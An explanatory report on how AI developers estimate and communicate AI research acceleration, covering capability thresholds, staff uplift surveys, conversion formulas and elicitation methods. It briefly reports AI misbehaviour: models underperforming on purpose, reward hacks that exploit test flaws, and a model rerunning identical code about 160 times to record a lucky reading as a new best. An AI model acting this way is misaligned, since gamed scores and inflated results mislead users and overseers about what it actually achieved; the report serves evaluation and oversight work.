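# Reporting estimates of AI research capability to regulators, the public and a company's own decision-makers

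## What these estimates measure and who receives them

AI research capability, which most documents call AI R&D capability, is how much of the work of AI research and development an AI system can do or speed up. At companies that build AI models, this work consists of writing and debugging training code, choosing and running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next. These companies estimate how much of it their own systems can do. Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, check those estimates or make their own.

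A developer may report a model's score on a set of research tasks, how much more its researchers get done with AI help, or how much faster its models improve from one year to the next. These estimates go under the same name, but they use different units and are not interchangeable. Writing for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that they are also getting harder to produce.

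### The feedback loop

A model that is good at training other models is dangerous mainly because of the models that come after it, so the danger is less obvious than that of a model that can help design a pathogen. A company uses its current model to help build the next one. If it helps much, the next model arrives sooner or turns out better, and then helps build the one after that. At its extreme, this process becomes recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) defines as AI systems designing, building and training their own successors without humans driving each step.

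In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic argued that the company was moving toward full AI self-improvement but had not yet reached it. According to Fortune, they reported that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that its engineers shipped roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Code is an input to research, so an eightfold increase in code does not necessarily mean an eightfold increase in findings.

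Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes two dangers of fast automated research. Research under human control could upset the balance of power within and between nations, and research by systems with dangerous goals of their own could end in catastrophe without any human intending it. The company's safety policy adds that faster AI research brings forward all other dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons, which leaves less time to test for them and prepare.

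Whether the loop would run away is disputed. AI speeds up some parts of research more than others, and the slow parts, such as waiting for a training run or finding enough computing power, can then limit the overall pace. AI could also be speeding up research while other sources of progress shrink, so that the overall pace hardly changes. METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is evidence on the other side. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR judged that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

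Outsiders can do little to check that last finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings.

The loop can also start before research is fully automated, because AI could speed up research a great deal while humans still do part of the work. METR (2026) criticised the February risk report for overlooking this.

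### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said in advance that it will treat the risk differently. The large developers build their published safety frameworks around these thresholds. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that a developer names capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then tests each model for them. Some frameworks specify particular safeguards for a threshold, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

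A threshold turns a continuous quantity into a yes or no. A company whose progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 is in nearly the same position as one at 2.1, but a threshold of 2 puts them in different categories. Small differences in an estimate, or in its wording, can therefore matter a great deal.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1*, which took effect in April 2026, gives two ways to meet the company's threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

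Because AI progress compounds, doubling its rate more than doubles the gain made in a year. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and its methods become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. Anthropic gives this example and warns that doubling researchers' productivity differs from doubling progress, since twice the input need not yield twice the progress. The warning addresses an ambiguity in Version 3.0, which spoke of compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that readers could take this to mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity.

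Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, changed the wording again, keeping the first route but making the second stricter. Progress must now be double the expected rate and also double the fastest rate the company has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant AI contributions. The trend must also seem *likely* to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas under version 3.1 it was enough that it *could*. Anthropic wanted to exclude cases in which AI-driven gains merely offset a slowdown elsewhere, because the threshold should mark the onset of runaway improvement. The company concedes that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has rewritten the wording twice in four months.

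Anthropic does not have to stop when it reaches the threshold. Its plans at that level include logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for threats, running ambitious security projects, and submitting risk reports to outside review. Its recommendations for the whole industry are separate and more demanding, and it says it cannot commit to following them alone.

The other two leading developers have drawn their lines elsewhere:

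- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, puts the "High" level for self-improvement at a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer for an assistant, compared with 2024, and reserves "Critical" for fully automated AI research or a comparably extreme speed-up.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 version, has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates and another for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost.

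The dates matter because companies often rewrite these documents. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The thresholds also measure different things. OpenAI's "High" level describes help to individual researchers, while the second route to Anthropic's threshold describes the pace of the whole enterprise. A reader therefore can't tell which company has the more capable model just from learning that one has crossed its threshold and another has not.

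A single company's threshold can produce two different answers. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, Anthropic had issued a system card (the public document describing a model's tests and their results) for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. There it stated that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's trajectory. Someone who read only one of them could easily have got the wrong idea.

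### Best case and ordinary case

An estimate also depends on the conditions of the test. Suppose a restaurant owner wants to know how many meals a new cook can make in an evening. She could give the cook clear recipes, some practice, and a chance to redo failed dishes. She could also add extra ovens, an assistant to chop, and someone to taste the sauce and suggest changes. If she then counts generously, she might get 90 meals. On an ordinary Friday, with one oven and customers who send back cold soup, she might get 50.

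*Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, extra attempts or training. It corresponds to what the owner does to bring out the cook's best work. *Affordances* are the time, computing power, internet access, hints, feedback and number of attempts that testers give a model, and they correspond to what the kitchen supplies. The two overlap, since an extra attempt counts as both. Developers also use "affordances" more loosely to mean the access a model has when it works inside an organisation.

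The 90 is an *upper-bound estimate*, made with generous affordances and scoring so that it is hard to exceed. Such an estimate is rarely a proven maximum, because a better recipe might yield 100. The 50 is a *realistic estimate*, made under the conditions in which people actually use the model. It goes out of date when those conditions change, as they would if the owner added a second oven. She would want the upper bound if she were worried about running out of plates, and the realistic estimate if she were taking bookings.

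Elicitation is easy to get wrong. Looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best, or prompting a model to reason in writing before it answers. It thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check whether a model with a low score lacked the ability, refused the task, or underperformed on purpose.

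### Three audiences

Three groups use the same underlying estimate for different purposes. The public, which includes customers, journalists and independent researchers, compares models and forms expectations about where AI is going. Regulators judge whether a developer has complied with the law and how much risk it is running. The company's own decision-makers choose whether to release a model, restrict it or pause. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on a risk assessment.

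| Audience | Decision it makes | Document it receives | What it can check for itself | Error it is most exposed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Which models to use and trust; what to expect of AI | System card; public version of the risk report | Released models, by testing them; little about unreleased models or redacted evidence | Taking a best-case result for everyday performance, or comparing figures that companies produced under different conditions |
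| Regulators | Whether the developer complies, and whether the risk calls for action | Legal filings and the developer's safety framework | Whether the documents agree with each other and with the law; underlying data only where they have the power to demand it | Taking "threshold not crossed" for a measurement, when it is a judgement under the company's own definition |
| The company's decision-makers | Release, restrict or pause | Unredacted risk report, with internal criticism of it | Nearly everything, including new tests on request | Relying on evidence that lags behind the models already in use |

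All three rows include or may draw on a risk report, which is a periodic assessment of the risks from all of a developer's models. The public version can give readers very little they can test. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence and thought the survey gave readers little information about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that came out later, so the public had been given a sound conclusion without adequate support. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, makes the broader complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026)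 that companies do not put their claims about risk in a standard form that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how company frameworks became a foundation for reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union. Definitions that a company wrote for itself can therefore shape what it later reports to regulators.

Decision-makers inside a company see far more, but they can still recognize an acceleration too late. Zinner traced successive drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that on 2 November the company added an admission that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Executives' decisions also don't depend only on the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that in April 2026 the company judged, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that its model Claude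 Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but still held it back from general release because of its hacking skills.

Some differences between what each audience receives are clearly justified, since a company has trade secrets and some details would help attackers, but others are harder to defend. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had a public and a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have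 been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement that the threshold had "not yet" been crossed was defensible, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards that view. But in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators still thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed, and readers could not have told from "not yet" how uncertain the judgment was. Should the public, regulators and a company's own decision-makers all get the same numbers, and in what form?

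## Choosing which quantity to report

A developer has to decide what an estimate should measure before it can decide who should see it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic published three figures for how much AI was helping its own work. Its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Its research staff thought they were producing about 4 times as much as they would without AI. The company estimated that AI had sped up its overall progress by a factor of less than 2. These figures cover roughly the same months, but they can all be right because they measure different things.

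### Code, output and progress

The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June essay by Favaro and Clark. It refers to the lines of code that a typical engineer merged (added to the company's shared codebase) per day in the second quarter of 2026. That count stayed flat from 2021 through 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. A July 2026 analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, puts the count at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Because the multiple more than tripled in six months, any report of it should include the quarter it describes.

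The ratio also needs a baseline, and Favaro and Clark give two. The introduction to their essay compares the present with 2021–2025, while the body compares it with 2024. Output was flat until the end of 2024, so 2024 alone gives the same ratio as 2021–2024. Including 2025 in the average would give a lower ratio, because output was already rising that year.

Anthropic warns that the 8 is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The company also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged to production in May 2026, counting only code it can trace to Claude. That share is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. The company's leaders have said 90% or more in public, but they included scripts and experimental code.

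The 4 comes from a March 2026 survey in which Anthropic asked 130 people across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The answers varied widely, and the median was about 4 times as much. Anthropic's April system card for the model gave the geometric mean, which a few very high answers distort less than they do an ordinary average, and that was also about 4.

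The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. It thought many respondents had not considered the subtleties of the question, and it cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Kwa recalls that the open-source developers in that study, in early 2025, thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the study is poor evidence of how much they help now, but it is better evidence that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

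People also give different answers about speed and about value. In a survey published in May 2026, the median reported gain was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of respondents' work (METR, 2026). People who work faster may spend some of the time they save on tasks that matter less. METR considers surveys useful because they cost little to run, but flawed because respondents struggle with complicated quantitative questions.

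Anthropic calculated the third figure, an overall multiplier below 2, in April by applying its best estimate of how strongly progress depends on researchers' output to its survey result. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described AI's effect on progress as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" and said that it came mainly from carrying out engineering work, with less from research judgment. It added that competition made it hard to be fully open about the internal measures behind this assessment, although it had published some of them in the essay. The company's capability threshold uses this third quantity, which is the one outsiders can check least.

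One reason for the gap between output and progress is that research needs computing power as well as labor, because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale. Another is that early impressions overstate the model's contributions. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed several times that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified.

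### Four meanings of uplift

"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Ryan Greenblatt separates them in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* (2026), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The "timelines" in the title are Greenblatt's forecasts of when AI will reach certain levels of ability.

Most forecasters want to know *serial labor acceleration* or, more plainly, *researcher uplift*. Suppose a company could give up AI and instead have all its staff do everything faster, including meetings, writing and thinking. The uplift is the speedup factor at which the company would be indifferent between the two. An uplift of 4 means that AI is worth as much to the company as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, without getting tired.

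In *parallel labor acceleration*, the company again gives up AI, but its staff grows by some factor instead of getting faster. The new people are as skilled and well informed as the existing ones. Greenblatt considers a given factor of parallel acceleration much less useful than the same factor of serial acceleration. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, each taking a day to set up and depending on the result of the one before. Staff who work twice as fast would spend five days on setup. Twice as many staff would still need about ten, because nobody can design the second experiment until the first is finished.

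*Current work acceleration* measures how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. It can be very large, because it includes work that nobody would have attempted without AI. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. Four years is a fair answer to how long the work would have taken, but the company had put this work off for a long time, so it presumably would not have had an engineer spend four years on it.

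The *share of work done by AI* is the easiest of the four quantities to count, but it is also the hardest to convert into any other measure. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. A reader who took the 60% to mean that humans did only the remaining 40% would infer that employees were 2.5 times as productive, rather than the 1.5 times they reported.

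Anthropic's survey wording, which restricts the question to projects that people would have worked on anyway, comes closest to measuring serial acceleration. The wording was not public when Greenblatt first wrote, and he complained that Anthropic seemed to claim a fourfold uplift while outsiders could not tell what the question was, how long people had spent answering it, or how far the company itself believed the result. The claim mattered to him because believing in a true serial acceleration of 4 would move his median forecast for AI that can automate coding from about four years away to about 1.3. His own guess was 1.55, held with low confidence, and 1.75 for research engineering alone.

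Anthropic has since answered part of the complaint by publishing more about the survey in its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt thanked the company in a later edit to his post on the forum LessWrong. He also wanted a third party to run such surveys in a standard form across companies. He would rather hear from employees who understand the definitions in detail than from a representative sample. That preference is sensible here, because a representative sample doesn't help if the respondents misread the question.

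Commenters on the post pointed out that bottlenecks can make survey results misleading too, because most employees could honestly report large gains while one slow step kept the company close to its old pace. Greenblatt accepted the logic but doubted that bottlenecks were the main reason for a low overall figure. Anthropic had already encountered a mild case of this when Claude was writing so much code that human review became a bottleneck.

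### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Kwa tried to estimate researcher uplift from the code figure, without relying on staff's self-assessments. He presents the result as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

He borrows a standard tool from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which gives total output from the quantities of two inputs. Here the inputs are code and everything else a researcher does:

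research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

The exponent β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If AI does nothing for the other work and code output rises by a factor M, then research output rises by M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and M at 8:

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The formula assumes that code can partly substitute for other work, so Kwa checked whether the uplift depends on how easily it can do so, and found that it changes little. If more code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would shift their time away from coding, and producing 8 times as much code would require a very large speed-up per hour, 23 times in one of his cases. That speed-up frees so much time for other work that the uplift is still 2.75. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers would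 spend nearly all their time on it, and coding only 4.2 times as fast per hour would produce 8 times as much code, giving an uplift of 3.07. Kwa can also exclude the extreme case in which other work is a strict bottleneck, because then no coding speed could more than double the amount of code.

The share of time spent coding matters far more. Kwa keeps this share, β, at one half throughout, though he is substantially uncertain about it and says a fuller analysis should vary it. He does not calculate the uplift for other values, but his formula gives 1.9 if coding took up 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took up 70%. A company could narrow this range considerably by publishing how its researchers spent their time before AI.

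The 8 could itself be inflated. Kwa gives three plausible ways in which the true uplift could be below 2:

- AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code to the tasks on which they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real increase would be 8 / 1.83, or about 4.4 times. When Kwa also assumes that AI helps less with high-stakes code, the uplift comes out between 1.84 and 2.08.
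- Much of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long-running AI jobs, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for the sake of one check. Nobody would have written these by hand.
- Researchers may be writing code because it has become fun. Kwa's model assumes that people divide their time so as to make the most research progress, which he calls somewhat dubious.

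The uplift could also be higher than 2.83, because the formula counts only AI's effect on code. If AI made the other half of the job 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.22. Code output was also still rising, and Kwa roughly extrapolates that it would pass 10 times the old level by the end of June. Weighing all this, he estimates an uplift of about 2.5.

By mid-2026 there were three estimates of researcher uplift at Anthropic: 4 from its staff, about 2.5 from Kwa and about 1.55 from Greenblatt. Greenblatt wrote earlier than Kwa, but that explains little of the difference between their estimates, because Kwa's formula gives 2.4 even for the first quarter's code figure. Kwa and Greenblatt disagree about how much of the extra output is worth having. Better data on code quality, which only Anthropic could supply, would help settle the disagreement.

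### From researcher uplift to AI progress

Researcher uplift still isn't the quantity in Anthropic's threshold. Greenblatt gets there in two steps.

The first step converts uplift into the *research speed-up*, the factor by which AI help speeds up AI research as a whole. Research needs people and computing power for experiments. If both grew by the same factor, research would go faster by that factor. Greenblatt's best guess at how they combine is:

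research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, the second term is 1, so a 4-times uplift gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15.

The second step converts the research speed-up into *overall AI progress*, the pace at which models improve from all causes. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of that progress to better methods, which research produces, and one third to larger training runs, which faster research does not enlarge. Only the two thirds speed up:

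(2/3 × 2.15) + (1/3 × 1) ≈ 1.75

Research has to go 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress, because two thirds of 2.5 plus one third is 2. Given the exponent, that speedup requires an uplift of about 5.3.

Kwa uses only the first step, which converts his uplift of 2.83 into a research speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. This is close to Greenblatt's 1.75 only by coincidence, because Greenblatt's figure is for all progress, not just research, and starts from an uplift of 4. Applying the second step to Kwa's figure would lower it to about 1.5.

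The same slip between quantities affects what counts as reaching the threshold. Kwa writes that Anthropic's threshold would not trigger until researcher uplift was about 3.5, the point at which research goes twice as fast. But the policy speaks of doubling AI progress, and in Greenblatt's model that takes 5.3. These are the uplifts that different people consider necessary for a doubling:

| Whose estimate | What doubles | Researcher uplift needed |
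|---|---|---|
| Kwa, using Greenblatt's exponent | Research speed | about 3.5 times |
| Greenblatt | Overall AI progress | about 5.3 times |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as Greenblatt understands its model | Overall AI progress | about 8 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Overall AI progress | about 40 times |

The last row comes from Anthropic's statement in April that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. The observed uplift was about 4 times, so doubling progress would take about 40 times. Greenblatt was very sceptical, and thought a true 40-times uplift would much more than double progress. His own formulas show progress speeding up more than 5 times at that level, although he trusts them only for uplifts below about 30 times.

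Anthropic did not publish its conversion, but we can roughly infer it. The arithmetic here is neither Anthropic's nor Greenblatt's. Suppose that progress is a power of uplift. If a 40-times uplift doubles the speed of progress, then 40^x = 2 and x is about 0.19. A 4-times uplift then speeds up progress by 4^0.19, or only about 1.3 times. Setting aside a third of progress for larger training runs, as Greenblatt does, raises the exponent to about 0.25 but still gives an answer of about 1.3. "Below 2" would then have been a very loose description. A reader who took it to mean 1.9 would have thought the company much closer to its threshold than one who took it to mean 1.3.

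Other evidence from Anthropic fits a low exponent. In a February 2026 podcast interview, quoted by a commenter on Greenblatt's LessWrong post, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15–20%. When 16 staff were surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6, their median estimate of uplift was a factor of 2 and the mean was about 2.5. Raising those figures to the power of 0.19 gives speed-ups of 14% and 19%, close to Amodei's guess. This is a weak test, because the survey was small and Amodei's remark was offhand, but it suggests that Anthropic had for some time assumed that large gains for staff meant small gains in progress.

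That assumption could be right. Everyone is guessing at the exponent, and Greenblatt finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those values, his two-step calculation gives an overall speedup of 1.3 to 2.1 times for a 4-times uplift, and doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 3.7 to 21 times. The same staff survey could therefore fall above or below the threshold depending only on the exponent. Part of the disagreement may also arise because Greenblatt estimates the speed of research at a given moment and deliberately leaves out diminishing returns, while Anthropic says that the returns to research effort diminish over time, which would make a lasting doubling harder to reach.

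Greenblatt suggested a less flattering explanation, that the survey may mostly capture staff impressions and Anthropic may have meant that progress would double when staff started answering "40". If so, the ten-times statement would be weak evidence of how much real uplift was still needed.

A later estimate casts doubt on the figure of 40. The central estimate in August's private risk report was just below 2. Under the simple power rule, researcher uplift would have had to rise from 4 to around 30 in about four months to produce that result. More likely, Anthropic had changed its conversion or was estimating something slightly different. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic never published the April conversion.

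### Progress from AI and progress from everything

A developer can also choose whether to report how fast its models are improving or how much of that speed comes from AI. Anthropic wants its threshold to track AI's contribution, because the overall pace also rises when a company hires people or buys more chips, and neither starts the feedback loop. It still measures the overall pace first, reasoning that AI has not accelerated progress if the overall pace has not increased.

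Kwa shows that a figure for AI's contribution can leave out the effect of growth in computing power. Suppose a company's computing power grows 8-fold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.52. AI's contribution, 3.52^0.55, has just reached 2. The extra computing power multiplies the pace of research by a further 8^0.45, or about 2.5, so research is going 5.1 times as fast as before. Readers who want to know whether AI is speeding up its own development should look at the 2, while those estimating how long governments have to prepare for the next model need the 5.1.

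The comparison point can also shift. Anthropic's survey compared Mythos Preview with no AI at all, which suits a threshold about AI's total contribution but doesn't show what the new model added. Staff put the median uplift at 4 times for Mythos Preview, and had earlier put it at 2 times for Claude Opus 4.6, so going by the medians, the new model roughly doubled the uplift.

### A rule for stating the figure

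A developer should name the quantity, the comparison point and the conversion it used. The headline figure should use the same quantity as the developer's own threshold, since readers will compare the two. That quantity is overall progress for Anthropic and something closer to researcher uplift for OpenAI's "High" level. The developer should also report the figure it measured next to the headline figure, because the conversion between them is usually the most doubtful part.

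Statements about AI research capability often leave the quantity unclear. The summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a later 2026 model, describes the model's ability to speed up internal research as "in line with current trends". The phrase includes no size or unit, and readers have to look elsewhere to learn what the trend is.

Under this rule, a report of the spring 2026 figures might read: "In March, 130 research staff estimated that they produced a median of 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. We think the true figure is lower. We assume that progress rises as the 0.19 power of researcher uplift, which implies that AI is speeding up our overall progress by at most 1.3 times." The 0.19 is only the exponent inferred above, and Anthropic may have used a different method. But a reader given those three sentences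 could have replaced 0.19 with 0.55 and seen how much the result changed. A developer that considers its conversion too sensitive to publish can have a third party review it privately, as Greenblatt proposed.

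## Producing an upper-bound and a realistic estimate

Even when a developer has specified what it is measuring, the figure depends on how testers ran the model. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test in which a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on an AI chip. The score is how many times faster the program becomes. The model runs inside a *scaffold*, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and Anthropic reports results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, with two of these. Opus 4.6 made the program 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one.

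Anthropic equates a 200-times speed-up with 8 hours of expert work and a 300-times speed-up with 40 hours. Changing the scaffold therefore moved the same model from just below the 8-hour mark to well above the 40-hour one.

| Model | Scaffold | Best speed-up | Highest mark passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252 times | 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190 times | 1 hour |
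| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427 times | 40 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | 399 times | 40 hours |

The experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score by a factor of 2.2, to 427. Switching to the newer Mythos Preview on the standard scaffold raised the score slightly less, by a factor of 2.1, to 399. A reader who saw only the models' names and final scores would think Anthropic's models were getting worse.

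Opus 4.5 also beat its successor on the standard scaffold. Each figure is a best result, which depends partly on luck, so the difference may mean little. For the same reason, 190 isn't quite a realistic estimate. A realistic estimate would use a typical run, with whatever scaffold the company's researchers normally use.

The hours apply only to this task. Mythos Preview passed the 40-hour mark, but Anthropic's staff listed managing ambiguous week-long tasks among its weaknesses. The company had used this suite for *rule-out evaluations*, tests that a model must fail before the developer can conclude that it lacks a capability. Recent models pass nearly all of them, so Anthropic now reports the scores only to compare models and did not use them to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold.

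### From one evaluation to two estimates

Testers should fix the realistic conditions before they see any scores, since otherwise they may be tempted to call whichever settings gave a convenient result "realistic". They can then get both estimates from the same set of tasks:

1. Write down how people actually use the model: the scaffold, the time and computing budget, the number of attempts, the human help, and what a colleague would accept as finished work. Run each task several times under these conditions. The average result is the realistic estimate.
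2. Set some tasks aside for experiments. Starting from the realistic conditions, make one setting more generous, note what happens to the score, and change it back before trying the next. Go through the scaffold, time, attempts and scoring in this way, and record the changes that didn't help as well as those that did.
3. Apply all the helpful changes together to tasks that played no part in the experiments. The result is the upper-bound estimate.

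Changing one setting at a time shows which settings matter and lets readers exclude any change they think is too generous.

The separate tasks are needed because testers who adjust their prompts until the model does well on certain tasks may end up with prompts that suit only those tasks. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. A suite of half a dozen tasks is too small to divide this way, so its owners would have to tune on similar tasks from elsewhere.

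METR used a similar procedure in November 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate, here 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR then varied the conditions to see whether it was badly underestimating the model. Some of the changes concerned *reward hacks*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

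| Change to the evaluation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None (METR's standard conditions) | 2 h 42 min |
| Using OpenAI's own Codex scaffold | Under 1 h, on a slightly different set of tasks |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting reward hacks as successes | 3 h 50 min |
| Making both scoring changes together | 5 h 15 min |

The last row shows why the combined run is necessary. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised the estimate by a factor of 1.28, and counting reward hacks as successes raised it by a factor of 1.42. Multiplying the two factors gives about 4 hours 55 minutes, 20 minutes less than METR found in the combined run. The gap is small here, but other settings could interact more strongly. For example, a scaffold that helps a model keep notes adds little in a ten-minute test but may help more in a longer one.

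OpenAI's own scaffold did much worse than METR's. METR suspects this is because OpenAI designed it for a different style of work than these tasks need. Using a realistic scaffold therefore gives a realistic estimate only if the tasks are realistic too.

METR also gave the model up to 32 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. Testers can reasonably stop adding resources when more of them barely changes the score, because resources are then no longer what limits it. When outside testers measured Mythos Preview's hacking skills, however, its performance was still rising at the token limit, so they had not found its maximum.

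### What repeated attempts do to a score

Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of single runs. The chance that it fails ten independent runs in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 89%. With five runs, it is about 67%. A tester who counts any success in ten runs can therefore report 89% for the same model that scores 20% on single runs.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated through the first half of 2026, reports that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts could help only with the mixed third, so ten attempts would solve about two thirds of the tasks at most. If the agent had had an even chance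 on every task, ten attempts would have solved 99.9% of them. A 20% average could likewise come from a model that always solves one task in five and never solves the others, and ten attempts would leave that score at 20%. Testers should therefore run the extra attempts and count the successes instead of relying on the formula.

Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. A computer can time ten kernels and keep the fastest, but nobody can pick the best of ten research plans as easily, and a researcher who picks one at random has the same 20% chance of success as with a single attempt. The best of ten attempts normally belongs in the upper-bound estimate, and should be used in the realistic estimate only if staff actually generate ten attempts and can easily check them.

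Repeating a measurement can also make noise look like an improvement. Anthropic reports that a user asked Mythos Preview to make some code faster. After finishing the real work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code, to get a lucky reading. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded 7.473 as a new best, a 1.4% gain that came only from luck.

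### Why an upper bound can be too low

A successful run proves that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different prompt or scaffold. Testers can't try them all, so to give an upper bound they have to assume that they have tried about as hard as anyone will. This assumption is safer if they have advantages that ordinary users lack, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or one with extra training on similar tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version along with the final one.

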